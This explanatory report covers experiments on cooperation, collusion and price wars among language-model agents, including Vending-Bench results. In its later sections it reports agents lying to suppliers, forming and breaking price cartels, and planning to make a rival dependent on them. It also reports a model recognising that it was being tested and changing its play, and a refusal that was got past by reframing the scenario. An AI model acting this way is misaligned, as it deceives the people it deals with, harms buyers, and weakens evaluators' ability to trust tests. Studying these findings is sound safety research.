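Two changes helped the aggressive strategies. When the researchers made each move go wrong 10% of the time, the aggressive type won 15% to 37% of the runs that started equal, probably because players found it harder to tell an attack from an accident. When they had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its strategies, the aggressive ones improved while the cooperative ones stayed about as good. The rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.57 against cooperative players. Owners who keep refining their agents' prompts could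 narrow the gap between aggressive and cooperative agents in the same way.

### Crowds of anonymous agents

Agents in a pair can punish each other, but AI agents share many resources, such as a website that slows down under heavy use, with crowds of strangers. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The agents played in groups of four or 64, and each could see only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. Users then tended to copy the model and instruction of others who had earned more.

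The table shows where the population ended up in three games. A welfare score of 100% is the best total the group could have achieved and 0% is the worst.

| Game | Group size | Public-spirited users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Paying for a public good | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
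| Harvesting a shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in the large groups and did a lot of damage. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because of group selection. Four public-spirited agents end up together by chance fairly often, they do well, and other users copy them. Groups of 64 all have nearly the same mix of agents, so this can't happen.

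The cost of contributing also helps to explain the first game. Each dollar that an agent contributes becomes two, which the whole group shares equally. The contributor gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only about 3 cents in a group of 64, so contributing costs almost twice as much in the larger group. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of group size with the effect of this higher cost.

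Selection also favoured some developers' models over others. In the large public-goods groups, 65% of users ended up with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agent and 16% with a selfish Gemini agent. Gemini's "selfish" strategies still contributed a good deal when they played one another, while GPT's contributed almost nothing. Both sets of users had given the same kind of instruction, but copying based on profit favoured the model that followed it more ruthlessly.

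That doesn't mean one company's models are generally more ruthless than another's. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied the 2025 method to newer models and found that Gemini was the aggressive one and OpenAI's models were cooperative. *Not a Monolith* (2026) extended the method to four Chinese labs and also found differences between them. A model that does well for its group in one game may do badly in another, so a buyer couldn't rely on a single cooperation score.

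### Comparing the experiments

| Study | What was copied | What was rewarded | Could victims respond? | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Reworded prompts of profitable agents | Accuracy, or using few tokens | No, there were no customers | Accuracy, or short wrong answers |
| Ying and colleagues | Nothing between agents; each revised its own instructions | Winning a contract | Rivals could object, but the client couldn't check | More deception |
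| El and Zou | Winning messages, through training | An audience's choice | No, the audience never learned the facts | More false claims in most cases |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Final wealth | Yes, later donors could give less | Generosity with Claude, meanness with GPT-4o |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | An instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral | Total score against all players | Yes, in the next round | Usually cooperative or neutral play |
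| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | A model and an instruction | Earnings in a group | Barely, because players were anonymous | Selfishness in large groups, a mixture in small ones |

Bad conduct spread most consistently where its victims could do nothing about it, as the theory of reputation predicts. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their models, games and measures of good conduct. GPT-4o's agents became less generous even though they could have withheld money from misers. A donor that gives nothing is not being dishonest, and only two of the six studies, those by Ying and colleagues and by El and Zou, measure honesty.

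The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons why cooperation in a toy experiment is weak evidence about real deployments. The games are too simple. Models react strongly to a scenario's wording, and they have probably read about the famous games in training. They may cooperate only because they aren't yet good at pursuing their own goals, and they may recognise that they are being tested.

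Willis and colleagues encountered the second problem in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could hide their findings from a colleague. It stopped refusing when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering, though the payoffs were the same. Both models also seemed to recognise the prisoner's dilemma even when the story avoided the language of game theory.

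The third objection has probably weakened as models have become more capable. It also matters less for selection than for predicting a single agent's behaviour, because owners who copy the top earner will spread its conduct whether the agent was shrewd or confused. Pilgrim and colleagues' result doesn't depend on any agent understanding its situation, so these criticisms affect it less than they affect the other results. Its main weakness is its simplicity, the first objection.

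The Cooperative AI Foundation would rather study separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep promises that put them at a disadvantage, prefer to end up ahead of others, or punish those who break rules. Researchers could test each property in many settings, then use simulations to check whether it has the expected effect on a group. The results would be easier to interpret, but experiments on selection would still be needed, because researchers can know how often an agent keeps its promises without knowing whether owners will copy it.

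None of these studies tests the case of Ana and Ben directly. The Lemon Market had buyers who could read reviews, but its designers fixed in advance which sellers would cheat. Pilgrim and colleagues copied the prompts of profitable agents but had no buyers. An experiment could combine the two by letting sellers' prompts vary in honesty, letting buyers discover faults a few rounds after paying, and copying the prompts that earned the most. Varying only that delay would show how quickly buyers must discover faults for honest sellers to spread.

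## Price wars and price fixing among AI sellers

In experiments, AI sellers have both colluded and fought price wars. Collusion helps sellers at their customers' expense, while a price war does the opposite, at least until some sellers go bankrupt.

Economists first studied automated collusion in programs much simpler than language models. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning. In this method, a program continually updates its estimate of the profit each price leads to. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. After long practice against each other, they charged more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and this punishment faded over several periods.

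Few firms would have trusted their prices to such a program, because it needs long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models don't have these drawbacks, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether they would also keep prices high.

### Sellers that never talk

Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 periods. Each period they set prices at the same time, then saw both prices and their own sales and profits. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit and weren't told that the competitor was also a program.

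Each item cost 1 unit of currency to make. Sellers that met only once would charge 1.47 in equilibrium, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Prices averaged 1.69 when the prompt reminded agents that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Another version of the prompt, which just repeated that agents should do nothing to undermine profit, led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers repeated this second version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. By the paper's demand formula, if both sellers charge 1.79 instead of 1.47, buyers lose about 28 units of currency a period and the sellers together gain about 20.

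An owner could cause this without meaning to. When asked, GPT-4 answered that it would not help sellers collude. Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones should make a price cut more tempting, but it left prices unchanged and made the agents write about price wars more often.

Those notes affected what the agents did. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 0.04 on average, while sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by about as much.

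The agents also responded to each other's price cuts, which Fish and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward and punishment. But with the prompt that led to the highest prices, a cut of 0.10 by one agent lowered the other's next price by only about 0.01, and a permanent cut of the same size would eventually lower it by about 0.02. By the same demand formula, an agent that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.82 would then earn about 37 a period instead of 34. Unless larger cuts provoked a much stronger reaction, these agents were avoiding price wars even though their rivals would barely have retaliated.

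Other AI systems have found different ways to keep prices up. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes language-model firms that divided a market by specialising in different products. It also cites work in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming shoppers without any agreement to do so.

### High prices without a cartel

High prices are weak evidence of collusion if language models trade badly for other reasons. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested how well the models trade in a double auction, the format most stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. Six trades at $2 would have given the traders a combined gain of $7.50, the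 most possible in a round. The table shows the fifth and last round, next to results from the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with people.

| Traders | Average price | Trades | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| People | $2.03 | 6 | not reported |

GPT-5.4 agents typically improved on the best offer by one cent and waited for the other side to give in, so rounds ended with profitable trades unmade. A regulator who took Gemini's $2.24 as proof of a sellers' cartel would have to conclude from GPT-5.4's $1.82 that its buyers had formed one. Struski and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out what prices language models reach without colluding before they call high prices collusive. (The smallest model did best, but the study wasn't designed to test the effect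 of size.)

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders who had private information about an asset and used Q-learning to decide how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price and gives the information away, so the traders earn most as a group if they all trade lightly. When noise traders placed few random orders, the programs could tell from the price that somebody had traded too heavily, and they learned to punish this by trading heavily themselves for a while. The researchers also found that poor learning can itself keep profits high.

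When there was a lot of noise trading, the programs couldn't detect a cheat, but they still earned more than competition should have allowed because they all made the same mistake. Suppose heavy trading brings either a gain of $112 or a loss of $88, for an average gain of $12, while light trading reliably earns $8. A program whose first heavy trades go badly will rate heavy trading as a poor choice and seldom try it again, so it never corrects that rating. A program that starts with good luck keeps trading heavily until it has a bad run, so most programs end up trading lightly.

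These programs resemble noise traders, since they act on a false belief that makes them richer. But the belief is profitable only while the others share it. A program that corrected the belief would trade more heavily and earn more than the rest, so copying the top earner could end this kind of collusion. It might not end the kind that relies on punishment, because the other programs would retaliate against any program that traded more heavily.

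### When sellers don't hold back

In Karten and colleagues' Crash simulation, some models fought ruinous price wars. Five firms sold an identical product for 365 simulated days. Each began with $500, paid $1 per item and $2 a day in overheads, and closed for good when it ran out of money. Every day, about 30 buyers each compared a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

When buyers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt (87%), as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4 (67%) and none of the 15 run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These totals cover three runs per model.

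Collapse became more likely when buyers compared more prices, because undercutting then won more customers. If all five firms charge different prices, they divide the buyers like this:

| Firm | Buyers see 1 price | Buyers see 3 prices | Buyers see 5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Second | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Third | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fourth | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Dearest | 20% | 0% | 0% |

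A firm gains nothing by undercutting rivals whose prices buyers never see. When buyers see all five firms' prices, four of the firms sell nothing, still pay their overheads and may be left with unsold stock. Each of those four has to undercut the leader or eventually go bankrupt. Under these conditions, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when the researchers had told all five firms never to sell below cost.

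The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. Its products are identical, so customers don't stay loyal to a firm that charges slightly more. Under the paper's formula, firms also pay a daily tax of 5% of their cash, which would use up an idle firm's $500 in 51 days and makes it hard to save for a price war.

The collapse hurt buyers. With so few sellers left, prices averaged $3.42 in the Gemini markets and $3.69 in the GPT-5.4 markets, against $1.94 where the Sonnet firms had all survived. Buyers also paid for the Sonnet firms' restraint, since five firms sharing the customers equally could have covered their overheads at about $1.33 before tax.

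Karten and colleagues treat such restraint as good conduct, and trained a small model to practise it. With that model in the market, the survival rate of its ordinary competitors rose from zero to 68%. However, their overall score for a market counts fraud, bankruptcies, price swings and sellers' profits but not how much buyers pay, so a cartel that kept prices steady and committed no fraud would score well.

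### Cartels and lies at the vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has seen agents fix prices, break price-fixing deals and lie to suppliers. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores the model on its bank balance after a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

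In an early 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price cartel, according to Claude World. It also got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from others. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 when it ran a machine alone, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

Its successor Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception, but also lower earnings. One would expect this if lying raised earnings, though two versions of a model differ in much more than honesty. In June, deception reappeared with Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, just as Ben's agent does. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that the model was the only one in its Arena round to propose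 fixing prices, and that it planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing a press report). If the three machines sold 90 bottles a day between them and buyers always chose the cheapest, each seller would make a daily profit of $19.50 if all kept the agreement, while Sol would make $57.60 by breaking it. Sol treated its rivals ruthlessly, but its customers saved only a cent on a price it had helped to raise. According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, but Opus 5 was close behind with about $7,000.

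The newest Arena round with published balances is from September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded and that all three deceived suppliers.

| Model | Conduct towards suppliers | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented price histories and misstated agreed terms | $9,235 | $8,094 |
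| Grok 4.7 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy | $10,537 | $7,930 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. It also earned the most of the three models when they had no rivals, so it may have won simply because it is better at running a vending machine. Every competitor was dishonest, so the round doesn't show what an honest one would have earned.

A low score may also reflect a model's suspicion of the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it, and suspected that customer complaints and failing suppliers were traps. It ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

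Agents can't dismiss real customers as part of a simulation, but a trial with real money has so far revealed little about honesty. On 30 November, Andon Labs let Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. One, which printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it had sold nothing and spent little on advertising, so an owner who copied the top-ranked agent would have copied the least active one.

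### Which sellers would spread

Most of these experiments compare fixed agents without copying the successful ones. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) comes closest to testing selection. Two GPT-5.2 agents set prices in four simulated markets, and a language model then read the records and rewrote their instructions. After three rewrites, the instructions recommended holding a steady discount to the competitor, avoiding identical prices, and following the competitor's price increases. Prices became steadier, including in new markets.

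But total profit did not rise significantly. Each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak (*p* = 0.03, for one of several rounds). Both sellers always used the same instructions, which the optimiser revised to raise their combined profit. The experiment therefore could not test the main threat to a cartel, which is that one seller undercuts the other and takes its customers.

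Fish and colleagues did pair sellers with different prompts. When an agent with the high-price prompt faced one with the reminder about undercutting, it charged more and earned less than its rival, even though it lowered its price somewhat in response. But two agents with the high-price prompt earned more than two with the reminder. The next table uses the paper's demand formula to show profits per period at two illustrative prices.

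| | Rival charges 1.80 | Rival charges 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.80 | 32.7 | 24.5 |
| Charge 1.65 | 36.2 | 28.9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between sellers. If owners choose their agents separately and copy the top earners, the type that charges less spreads and buyers benefit. The result changes if rivals tend to use the same software. If a fraction *r* of sellers always face a rival of their own type and the rest face a random one, the type that charges more can spread, even from very small numbers, once *r* is above about 0.55.

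Competition between software companies could push *r* up. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, already use generative AI to help set fares. A software company that supplies only one seller in a market does best with an agent that undercuts the other sellers. If it supplies every seller, its customers earn more with agents that keep prices high, and they may therefore recommend it to sellers elsewhere.
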